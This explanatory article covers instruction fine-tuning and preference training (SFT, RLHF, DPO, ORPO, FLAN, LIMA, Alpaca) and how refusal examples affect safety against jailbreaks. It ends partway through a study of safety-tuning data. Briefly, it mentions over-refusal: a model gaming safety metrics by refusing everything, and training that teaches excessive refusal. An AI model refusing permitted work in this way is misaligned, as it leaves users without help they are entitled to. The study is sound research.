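# Supervised Instruction Fine-Tuning for Helpful and Safe Language Models

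## What is supervised instruction fine-tuning, and how does preference training differ?

Supervised instruction fine-tuning turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. Developers collect requests in ordinary language, pair each with a good answer, and train the model to reproduce the answers. At first, the method made models useful on tasks that were not in their training data. Developers later added answers that decline harmful requests, to make the models safer too. Most assistants then go through preference training, in which the model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. A common claim is that attacks succeed more easily against a model that learned to refuse from examples alone than against a preference-trained one. Testing this claim requires knowing what each kind of training rewards and penalises, most of which is visible in the loss, the number that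 training reduces.

### What a base model does

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, it learns only to assign a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far, using a very large body of text. The result is a base model. When given a question, a base model continues the text, and the likely continuation may well be another question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, as many quizzes do.

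*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives several examples of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, continuing a prompt instead of answering it. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 returned three more requests for stories. Asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time, so a base model can answer but doesn't do so reliably. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, described GPT-3 in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) as "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which introduced an early instruction-tuned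 model called FLAN, suggests a related cause, which is that models do worse on prompts unlike their pretraining text, and a bare instruction with no worked examples is often such a prompt.

A base model usually has the knowledge to answer a question before any fine-tuning. Lambert gave the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

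### Training on answers

The unit of supervised fine-tuning is the demonstration: one prompt with the answer the model should imitate. Developers wrap each demonstration in a fixed format, with special markers showing where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins, and then train with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. For one demonstration the loss is

loss = − Σ log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

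where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer only and the logarithm is the natural one. A target token to which the model already gives probability 1 adds nothing. A target token that the model considers unlikely adds a lot.

Suppose the demonstrated response to a harmful request is a three-token refusal, and the model currently gives those tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their contributions to the loss are 0.693, 0.223 and 0.105, which add up to about 1.02. The model would write this exact refusal with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and −log 0.36 gives the same loss. About two thirds of the loss comes from the first token, which has the lowest probability.

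Training only on answer tokens is a practical choice. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) set the loss to zero on every token of the user's prompt, so that their model learned to write answers and not user queries. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is typically one to two orders of magnitude lower than in pretraining, according to Lambert. OLMo 2, a fully open model, used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 in pretraining and a rate of 0.00001 in supervised fine-tuning.

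The formula has no term specific to safety. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, write it as one loss over a dataset that combines ordinary instructions and their answers with harmful prompts and safe refusals. The model is trained to imitate the refusals in the same way as the ordinary answers.

### Training on comparisons

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked, rather than demonstrations. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A person who could not write a good answer may still recognise one. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time,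 so the judgements are noisy.

The classic use of these pairs is to train a reward model, a language model whose output layer gives a single number, the score, in place of next-token probabilities. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a judge preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. The loss for one pair is

reward-model loss = − log σ( score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer )

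where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the loss is 0.31. Swap the scores and it is 1.31. Adding the same constant to both changes nothing, so the scores have no absolute meaning.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the language model. Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tune a model on demonstrations, then train the reward model. In the third step, the fine-tuned model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the fine-tuned model to make high-scoring answers more likely. PPO maximises the average score minus a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the supervised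 model it started as. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd text that the reward model scores too highly, since a reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it was trained on. The third step takes the most computation of the three. For the 175-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the RLHF version took 60, though pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640.

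Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the same penalised objective and use the fact that its best solution has a known form. Write p for the model in training and q for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually the supervised one. The ideal p gives each answer a probability proportional to q(answer) × e^(score/β). Solving for the score gives

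score = β × log( p(answer) / q(answer) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The reward-model loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

DPO loss = − log σ( β × [ log( p(chosen) / q(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / q(rejected) ) ] )

The expression in square brackets is the log-ratio margin. It measures how much further the model has moved towards the chosen answer than towards the rejected one, relative to the reference model.

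Before the first update, p and q are identical, so the margin is 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, the margin becomes 5. With β at 0.1, σ(0.5) is about 0.622 and the loss falls to about 0.474. The pair also has less influence on the next update, because DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the model still orders it, and that weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.38. With β at 0.5, the same margin would give a loss of 0.08. A larger β therefore lets the model fit the preference data while staying closer to its reference.

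A margin of 5 also results if the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 6. Lambert reports that DPO does tend to lower both probabilities in practice, the rejected one by more. The lost probability must move to other answers, possibly ones that appear in none of the training pairs. It is unclear how much this matters, but it is one possible explanation for why methods that sample fresh answers during training can do better.

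Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) keeps the supervised loss and attaches a comparison to it. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, designed it to work in a single stage, with no reference model and no supervised stage beforehand:

ORPO loss = supervised loss on the chosen answer − λ × log σ( log( odds(chosen) / odds(rejected) ) )

The odds of an answer are P / (1 − P), where P is the answer's average probability per token (a geometric mean). The supervised part is averaged over tokens in the same way. *RainbowPO* (2024), a later paper on combining preference methods, describes this averaging as a form of length regularisation, because long answers are not at a disadvantage merely for having more token probabilities to multiply.

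The three-token refusal from before has P = 0.71 and odds of about 2.46, so the supervised part of the loss is 0.34. If the rejected answer, a harmful one, has P = 0.6 and odds of 1.5, the comparison part is 0.48. Hong and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. At 0.1, the comparison adds only 0.05 to the total, so most of the loss still comes from imitation, with a mild push away from the rejected answer.

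### Where the two kinds of training differ

| Method | Data for each prompt | Does a worse answer count in the loss? | Usual source of the answers | Other models needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | One answer | No | People or another model | None |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | Several answers, of which the best stays | No | The model itself | Reward model |
| RLHF | An answer and its score | Yes, through low scores | The model itself | Reward model, reference model |
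| DPO | A preference pair | Yes | Earlier or other models, sometimes the model itself | Reference model |
| ORPO | A preference pair | Yes | As for DPO | None |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate target answers, without showing it rejected ones. The loss raises the probability of each target token, and other tokens lose probability only because the total must stay at 1. It treats a harmful continuation and a harmless misspelling as equally wrong. To test the effect of this, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers rose together during training, and some rejected answers ended up more probable than the chosen ones.

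This result comes from one small model. Both replies in each pair are dialogue responses to the same prompt, so we would expect the probability of both to rise somewhat as the model learns to write dialogue. The result shows that imitating good answers doesn't necessarily make bad ones less likely, which is one reason to suspect that models trained this way are vulnerable to attack. It doesn't show that training on refusals makes a model more willing to comply.

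The other structural difference is who writes the text the model trains on. In supervised fine-tuning, a person or another model usually writes the answer, and the "earlier tokens" in the formula always come from that answer. The model gets no practice continuing from its own words, including its own mistakes. In RLHF, the model writes every answer itself and gets a score for the whole answer, so a reply that opens politely and then goes wrong can score badly.

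DPO sits between these two. Its pairs may come from the model being trained, but they often come from other models. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, were trained with chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Lambert concludes from the comparisons so far that DPO and its relatives perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning, and that the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice of DPO variant. If he is right, a safety gain is weak evidence that a new loss function helped when the data changed as well.

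Rejection sampling fine-tuning combines elements of both approaches. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developers fine-tune on the highest-scoring answer as if it were a demonstration. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, only the first becomes training data. The loss is supervised, but the training answers are written by the model itself and selected according to preferences. Touvron and colleagues used this method for most versions of Llama 2-Chat and counted it as a form of RLHF. Because it depends on judgements of which answer is better, it belongs with preference training in the broad sense, even though the rejected answers don't enter the loss.

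Preferences can reach a supervised model even less visibly through its demonstrations. The safe refusals that Lu and colleagues used as demonstrations came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model. The student model was trained to copy this text, including whatever it reflected of GPT-4o's preference training on how to decline a request. "Trained on examples alone" therefore describes the loss and may give little information about where the examples came from. The label "preference-trained" also needs care because RLHF and DPO normally start from a supervised model. Most tests of "supervised against preference-trained" therefore compare a supervised stage with that stage plus preference training.

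### Helpfulness, harmlessness and attack

Ouyang and colleagues call a model helpful if it helps users solve their task, which includes following instructions and inferring what users want when a prompt is unclear. A harmless model does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment. These goals can conflict. Touvron and colleagues give the example of detailed bomb-making instructions, which would help the person asking but are unsafe. Because of such conflicts, they had annotators judge helpfulness and safety separately.

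A refusal is an answer that declines the request, with or without an explanation. Models needed to learn to refuse partly because instruction tuning had made them better at following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and the finished models mostly did what users asked, even when that could lead to real harm. OpenAI's announcement of those models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), acknowledged that following instructions may make a model easier to misuse and described reliable refusal as an open research problem.

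A jailbreak is an input designed to make a safety-trained model give an answer it would normally refuse. The standard measure of resistance is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under attack. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of six training objectives, used the same classifier to judge which answers were harmful for every model, so its rates are comparable with one another. A different judge or set of attacks could give quite different rates for the same models.

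A model can also get an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything or writing nonsense. Ouyang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they measured toxic language. Their supervised model was the least toxic of the models they compared, but people also liked its answers least, perhaps because it wrote very short or degenerate replies.

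## How did training on instructions make language models helpful?

Before instruction tuning, developers usually fine-tuned a separate copy of a model for each task, such as translating text or sorting reviews into positive and negative. Instruction tuning trains a single model on many tasks, each described in a written instruction. Developers hoped the model would learn to follow instructions in general, and so manage tasks it hadn't been trained on.

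### FLAN and the test on unseen tasks

Google researchers tried training on instructions in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They started from LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters, and collected 62 public datasets that already paired inputs with correct outputs. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turn an example into an instruction. For instance, an English sentence and its French version become a request to translate the sentence, with the French as the answer. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a given review was positive.

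The team then fine-tuned LaMDA-PT on a mixture of this data, with at most 30,000 examples from any one dataset. Training ran for 30,000 updates of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens in total. The pretraining data had 2.49 trillion tokens, roughly 10,000 times as many.

The FLAN team used a strict definition of an unseen task in their test. Some earlier work had counted a task as unseen if the model had not trained on that particular dataset, even if it had trained on a very similar one. The FLAN team instead held out whole clusters of similar datasets. To test natural language inference, they trained a model on no inference datasets and also removed the paraphrase datasets, because the two tasks are so similar. They therefore had to fine-tune a separate model for each cluster they tested.

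Given only an instruction (the zero-shot setting), FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On 10 of them, it also beat GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt (the few-shot setting). These counts slightly overstate how well FLAN would do for an ordinary user, because they use whichever of the ten templates did best on a separate development set, which an ordinary user doesn't have. GPT-3 was also pretrained differently, so it is cleaner to compare FLAN with LaMDA-PT, the same model before fine-tuning. Instruction tuning improved LaMDA-PT on most datasets, with strong results in inference, question answering and translation.

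Instruction tuning helped much less on tasks that already resembled pretraining. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven tests of commonsense reasoning and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to), many of which ask the model to finish an incomplete sentence. This fits the idea that base models do badly on bare instructions because such prompts are unlike their pretraining text.

The researchers ran three further experiments to find the source of the gains. In the first, they held out three clusters and trained on one to seven of the others. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with each cluster they added except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven.

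The second experiment removed the instructions from training. One model was trained on only inputs and outputs, and another on inputs labeled with the name of the task and dataset. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on held-out clusters, so practice on many tasks doesn't explain the whole gain. The comparison is slightly unfair to the first model, because the test used instructions and its training didn't. But the model trained with labels did worse than FLAN even when the test used labels.

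The third experiment varied model size. Instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it for models with 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million. The team suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up a small model's capacity and left none for learning to follow instructions in general.

### Flan 2022: more tasks, and more ways of posing them

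Later work counts against that explanation. In 2022, Chung and colleagues, also at Google, instruction-tuned the T5 and PaLM model families on a far larger collection called Flan 2022. To examine which features of the collection mattered, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, fine-tuned five sizes of T5, up to 11 billion parameters, on random subsets ranging from eight tasks to the full set. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks, and only the smallest model's accuracy peaked before the full set. Models with far fewer than 8 billion parameters could thus keep improving with more than a thousand tasks, although T5 differs from LaMDA-PT in architecture as well as size.

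Flan 2022 has 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. It merges the 2021 FLAN data with two other public collections, P3 and Super-Natural Instructions, and adds some reasoning, dialogue and programming data. Four design choices set it apart:

- The prompts are mixed. Some give only an instruction and others add worked examples.
- Some of the answers are chains of thought, which write out the reasoning before the result.
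- Input inversion creates new tasks from old ones, by giving the model an answer and training it to write the question.
- The researchers weighted the sources instead of sampling them equally. They left out one source at a time, saw how much performance dropped, and set the final weights partly by intuition.

Longpre and colleagues measured the effect of each choice by removing one at a time and retraining T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first zero-shot and then few-shot. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 difficult tasks. Neither was in the training data.

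| Training data for T5-XL | Tasks seen in training | Chain-of-thought tasks | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Flan 2022 | 73.8 / 74.8 | 35.8 / 34.1 | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 |
| Without chains of thought | 73.3 / 73.2 | 28.8 / 24.6 | 47.5 / 46.9 | 18.2 / 30.0 |
| Without input inversion | 73.8 / 74.1 | 32.2 / 23.5 | 41.7 / 41.2 | 18.4 / 24.2 |
| Without balancing | 71.2 / 73.1 | 32.3 / 30.5 | 45.4 / 45.8 | 15.1 / 24.3 |
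| Without few-shot prompts | 72.5 / 62.2 | 38.9 / 28.6 | 47.3 / 38.7 | 27.6 / 30.8 |
| FLAN 2021 data only | 68.4 / 56.3 | 24.6 / 22.7 | 41.4 / 34.8 | 28.1 / 28.3 |

Removing input inversion made almost no difference on tasks the model had trained on, but it lowered MMLU scores by about 9 points zero-shot and 11 points few-shot. A developer who looked only at the training tasks would have concluded that input inversion was useless.

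Training on a mix of zero-shot and few-shot prompts also helped. Including some few-shot prompts raised zero-shot MMLU by 3 points, though a trade-off between the two settings would have been unsurprising. Longpre and colleagues say that mixing helps in every setting, but their model did slightly better zero-shot on both the chain-of-thought tasks and BIG-Bench Hard when it was trained without few-shot prompts.

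The number of tasks is a poor measure of variety. T5-XL scored 35.6% on zero-shot MMLU when trained only on Super-Natural Instructions, which has around 1,600 tasks, and 41.4% when trained on the 62 datasets of the original FLAN. Longpre and colleagues note that collections count tasks differently, and that a model may gain little from adding more tasks from the same source.

### From benchmark tasks to real requests

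Most of these tasks came from research datasets, which tend to contain questions with short answers that a program can mark. But when Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI's models, they found that about 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering.

To begin building its InstructGPT models, OpenAI had about 40 contractors write answers to some 13,000 training prompts. The contractors wrote the first prompts themselves, because people seldom sent instructions to a base model that didn't follow them. They made some prompts up freely, included worked examples in others, and based others on uses that customers had described when applying for access. OpenAI trained early models on these demonstrations, let customers try the models on a test page, and collected what they typed. It took at most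 200 prompts from any one user and kept the users in the training and test sets separate.

Ouyang and colleagues also compared this data with FLAN's. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN data and, separately, on the data behind T0, another model instruction-tuned on public datasets. Each run used about a million examples, about 77 times the number of prompts in the supervised set. Both models did better than plain GPT-3, and about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt. But contractors preferred the FLAN version to the model trained on human demonstrations only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 version only 26.8% of the time.

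The test favoured the demonstrations, because its prompts came from the same customers' page as the training prompts, and the judges were mostly the contractors who had written the answers. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, used a different test. They gave models 119 unseen tasks from Super-Natural Instructions and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference answer. An early InstructGPT model trained on human demonstrations scored 40.8, while GPT-3 fine-tuned on other tasks from Super-Natural Instructions scored 49.5. Each kind of data did best on its own kind of test, so "helpful" in these papers partly means "similar to the training data". For an assistant, customers' requests are the more relevant test.

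Ouyang and colleagues trained their supervised model for 16 passes over the demonstrations. Loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after the first pass, but further passes still improved both human ratings and reward-model scores. The team then chose the final supervised model by its reward-model score. Preferences therefore had some influence on the model used as a preference-free baseline in later comparisons with preference training.

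### Models that write the training data

Collecting thirteen thousand human-written answers is expensive, and OpenAI did not release its data. Wang and colleagues had a model write the data instead. They began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one example. At every step, they showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six from the human set and two that GPT-3 had written earlier, and had it write new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new instruction.

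For classification tasks, GPT-3 instead wrote the label first and then an input to match. When it wrote the input first, it tended to produce inputs that all had the same label, such as only grammatical sentences for a task about finding grammar errors. A filter dropped any new instruction that overlapped too much with an existing one, along with answers that merely repeated the input. The result was 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples.

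Many of the examples had errors. One of the researchers checked 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. Only 54% of the examples were valid in every part. Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its score on the 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, almost level with the early InstructGPT model. When the researchers wrote 252 more practical requests and rated the answers themselves, the fine-tuned model was about 5 percentage points behind InstructGPT.

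GPT-3 could improve by training on its own flawed output, probably in large part because it had failed the test for reasons that had little to do with knowledge. Wang and colleagues found that the base model usually wrote irrelevant and repetitive text and didn't stop where it should, which would produce a very low overlap score regardless of its knowledge. A factually wrong answer can still be an example of answering the question and then stopping.

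Correct answers helped further, though. When the researchers had a newer OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, rewrite all the answers, the fine-tuned model did 10% better on the practical requests. Adding more data of the original quality brought smaller and smaller gains, with almost none beyond 16,000 instructions.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, had text-davinci-003 write all 52,000 of their demonstrations for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, in three hours for less than $100. Five of the researchers compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

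Alpaca made instruction tuning affordable for almost any research group. The test was too weak to show that it nearly equaled text-davinci-003, because it used a modest set of single requests and the judges had built Alpaca. Taori and colleagues said that the evaluation might be too narrow and that Alpaca made up facts even more often than text-davinci-003. It once wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. They also wrote that they had not designed adequate safety measures, and they later took the public demo down.

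Alpaca's fine-tuning used only a supervised loss, but its demonstrations came from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The refusals that Lu and colleagues used also came from a preference-trained model, GPT-4o.

### LIMA and the case for very little data

Half-wrong answers had taught GPT-3 to follow instructions, so a small number of excellent ones might do better. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 demonstrations. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of fiction from Reddit and 50 examples from Super-Natural Instructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They made the prompts as varied as possible but kept all the answers in the style of a helpful assistant. To get that style from Stack Exchange, they kept only highly rated answers of moderate length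 that were not written in the first person.

| Model | Supervised data | Who wrote the answers | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN (2021) | 62 datasets, up to 30,000 examples from each | Existing research datasets | LaMDA-PT, 137B |
| Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM (2022) | 1,836 tasks, about 15 million examples | Mostly existing research datasets | T5 and PaLM, up to 540B |
| InstructGPT, supervised stage (2022) | About 13,000 prompts | About 40 contractors | GPT-3, up to 175B |
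| Self-Instruct (2022) | 82,439 examples | GPT-3 | GPT-3, 175B |
| Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 examples | text-davinci-003 | LLaMA, 7B |
| LIMA (2023) | 1,000 examples | Forum users, wikiHow writers and the researchers | LLaMA, 65B |

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of cases against text-davinci-003, 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4, the strongest model of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a LLaMA of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

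Experiments on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA were designed to separate the effects of the quality, variety and quantity of training examples, with ChatGPT grading the helpfulness of the model's responses from 1 to 6. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point. Varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than wikiHow's uniform "how to" titles, although the two sources differ in other ways. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples brought no improvement. Llama 2's developers also came to prefer fewer, better examples.

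Adding a few examples of a kind missing from the training data could have a large effect. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no conversations, and in ten test conversations it failed on 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations, and the retrained model failed on 1 of 46 turns. The original data covered safety only partly, with 13 examples that declined a harmful request in whole or in part, and LIMA gave safe answers to 6 of 10 malicious test prompts.

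Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis based on these results. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. The hypothesis also matters for safety, because a model that has only learned a style of refusing would still have whatever harmful knowledge it picked up in pretraining.

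### Is alignment superficial?

One weakness in LIMA's evidence is that people and chatbots judged the answers by preference, and a fluent, pleasant answer can win such a comparison while being wrong. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested this in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* with Llama 3 8B, an open Meta model. They fine-tuned one copy on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the same answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's less than 1% of the time.

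This is a striking failure of preference judgements, at least for maths. The judge did prefer the more accurate model on questions that need several steps of reasoning about facts.

Raghavendra and colleagues also measured how performance grows with the number of examples. For every model and task they tried, accuracy roughly followed a power law,

accuracy ∝ D^(1/b)

where D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 10, for instance, ten times the data would multiply accuracy by 10^0.1, or about 1.26. Returns diminish under such a law, but there is no point at which the model has learned the style and is finished. When the researchers sorted the mistakes by type, formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while errors of reasoning kept falling up to the full training set. They called the hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

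Part of the disagreement is over what "superficial" means. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) defined it in terms of a language model's final linear layer, which turns the output of the many earlier layers into next-token probabilities. They counted as superficial whatever a model can gain from changes to this layer alone, because such changes affect the choice of words but not how the model relates the earlier tokens to one another. They trained only the final layer of the base Llama 2 model to match the probabilities of Llama 2-Chat, the assistant built from that base model.

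For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on school maths rose from 3.7% to 14%. The full chat model scored 23%, so this was a little over half its gain. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the share of true and informative answers rose from 34% to 66%, close to the chat model's 68%. On a set of harmful questions, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 66% to zero, matching the chat model, whereas fine-tuning on LIMA's data had raised it to 84%. In this test, the change needed for refusing was therefore entirely superficial in Chen and colleagues' sense, unlike the change needed for maths. However, the harmful questions were plain requests, and a model that refuses all of them may still give unsafe answers to prompts designed to get around its refusals.

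Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, rejected the final layer as the boundary. They saw no reason why knowledge should count as already present only if a linear layer can read it out. They proposed instead to measure how much information it takes to adapt a model. The complexity of a task T at a performance level δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

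C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

The conditional version, C(T, δ | model), lets the program use a given model's weights without counting them toward its length. On this reading, the hypothesis is that many tasks would need a very long program from scratch, but only a short one if the program can use a pretrained model.

Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, so the researchers looked for short ones that work. Some contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them. Others contained a small set of extra weights or a compressed prompt. Before adaptation, the three models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%.

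These numbers are compatible with the power laws of Raghavendra and colleagues, because a pretrained model needs very little information to do a task fairly well but can need a lot to reach its best possible performance. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, performance on GSM8K levelled off only with programs of around 6 gigabytes.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to decide how short a program or how high a score the hypothesis requires, so they report the full trade-off between length and score instead of a verdict. Their new definition also counts only the finished program, not the work of finding it. Even if a few hundred bytes are enough to adapt a model, a developer could need a large dataset to find them.

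I would put the position roughly like this

The evidence supports a weaker claim than LIMA's. A few good examples can teach a strong base model to respond in the style of an assistant and bring out much of what it already knows, but harder skills keep improving with more and better training.

### What has replaced these models

The successors to FLAN, InstructGPT, Alpaca and LIMA still use the supervised loss, but they learn from very different answers. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a shift from short answers to long chains of thought in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. Each demonstration now consists of a prompt, extended reasoning and a final answer, and the model learns to reproduce both the reasoning and the answer. Flan 2022 included some chains of thought among many other kinds of examples, but they are now the main fine-tuning data for reasoning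 models.

Supervised fine-tuning is also less often the last stage of training, because developers commonly use it to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. If fine-tuning pushes nearly all the probability onto the demonstrated solution, the model has few alternatives left to explore in the next stage. Yu and colleagues describe methods that avoid this by leaving some probability on other plausible tokens. Other methods replace expert solutions with correct ones that the model wrote itself, because training on text unlike its own can damage abilities it already had.

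These harder tasks can require far more than a thousand examples in a consistent style. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes an agent that fixes software problems over many steps. As the number of supervised examples grew from zero to 60,000, the share of problems it solved rose from 6.2% to 57.8%, with the gains levelling off only after about 48,000. The agent also came to need fewer turns per problem, about 94 instead of 115.

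Quality still matters at this scale. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), doubling a varied set of reasoning examples of mixed quality left average accuracy almost unchanged and lowered maths accuracy by 4.92%. Adding only 0.4% more data, made up of high-quality examples with deeper reasoning, improved the average. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) explains such differences by how many kinds of instruction a dataset covers and how much new information each one adds, and finds that both correlate closely with the fine-tuned model's performance.

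## How do written examples teach a model to refuse, and when do they teach it to refuse too much?

General instruction datasets such as Alpaca pair thousands of requests with helpful answers but contain hardly any requests that an assistant should decline. A model tuned on this data learns to answer requests but learns little about distinguishing harmful ones from others.

In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) fine-tuned eight open base models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3, on Alpaca and sent them harmful requests from four public test sets. On every set, all eight gave harmful answers more often after fine-tuning than before. On HarmBench, one of the four, the average rate of harmful answers rose from about 29% to 40%.

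Most of the base models probably gave fewer harmful answers because they gave fewer usable answers of any kind. Mistral's base model, for example, scored 2.8 out of 5 for helpfulness on ordinary requests, against 4.4 after fine-tuning. Qwen 3 is an exception. Its base model was almost as helpful as the tuned version, yet it gave harmful answers to only 7% of HarmBench requests, against 36% after tuning. Fine-tuning on Alpaca seems to have removed caution that this model already had.

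### Adding a few hundred refusals

The obvious fix is to add safety examples, which pair a harmful prompt with a safe answer. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how many a model needs. They drew 2,000 questions at random from a public Anthropic dataset of attempts to get harmful answers from a model. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, turned each question into an instruction and wrote a safe response, usually a refusal. The researchers reviewed the responses by hand.

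They then mixed 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 Alpaca instructions, and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. The three models behaved similarly, so the main results are for LLaMA 7B.

| Test set | Prompts | Content |
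|---|---|---|
| I-MaliciousInstructions | 100 | Harmful instructions written by an OpenAI model and edited by hand |
| I-CoNa | 178 | Instructions to produce hateful statements |
| I-Controversial | 40 | Instructions to argue for extreme views on topics such as immigration |
| Q-Harm | 100 | Mostly harmful questions from HH-RLHF |
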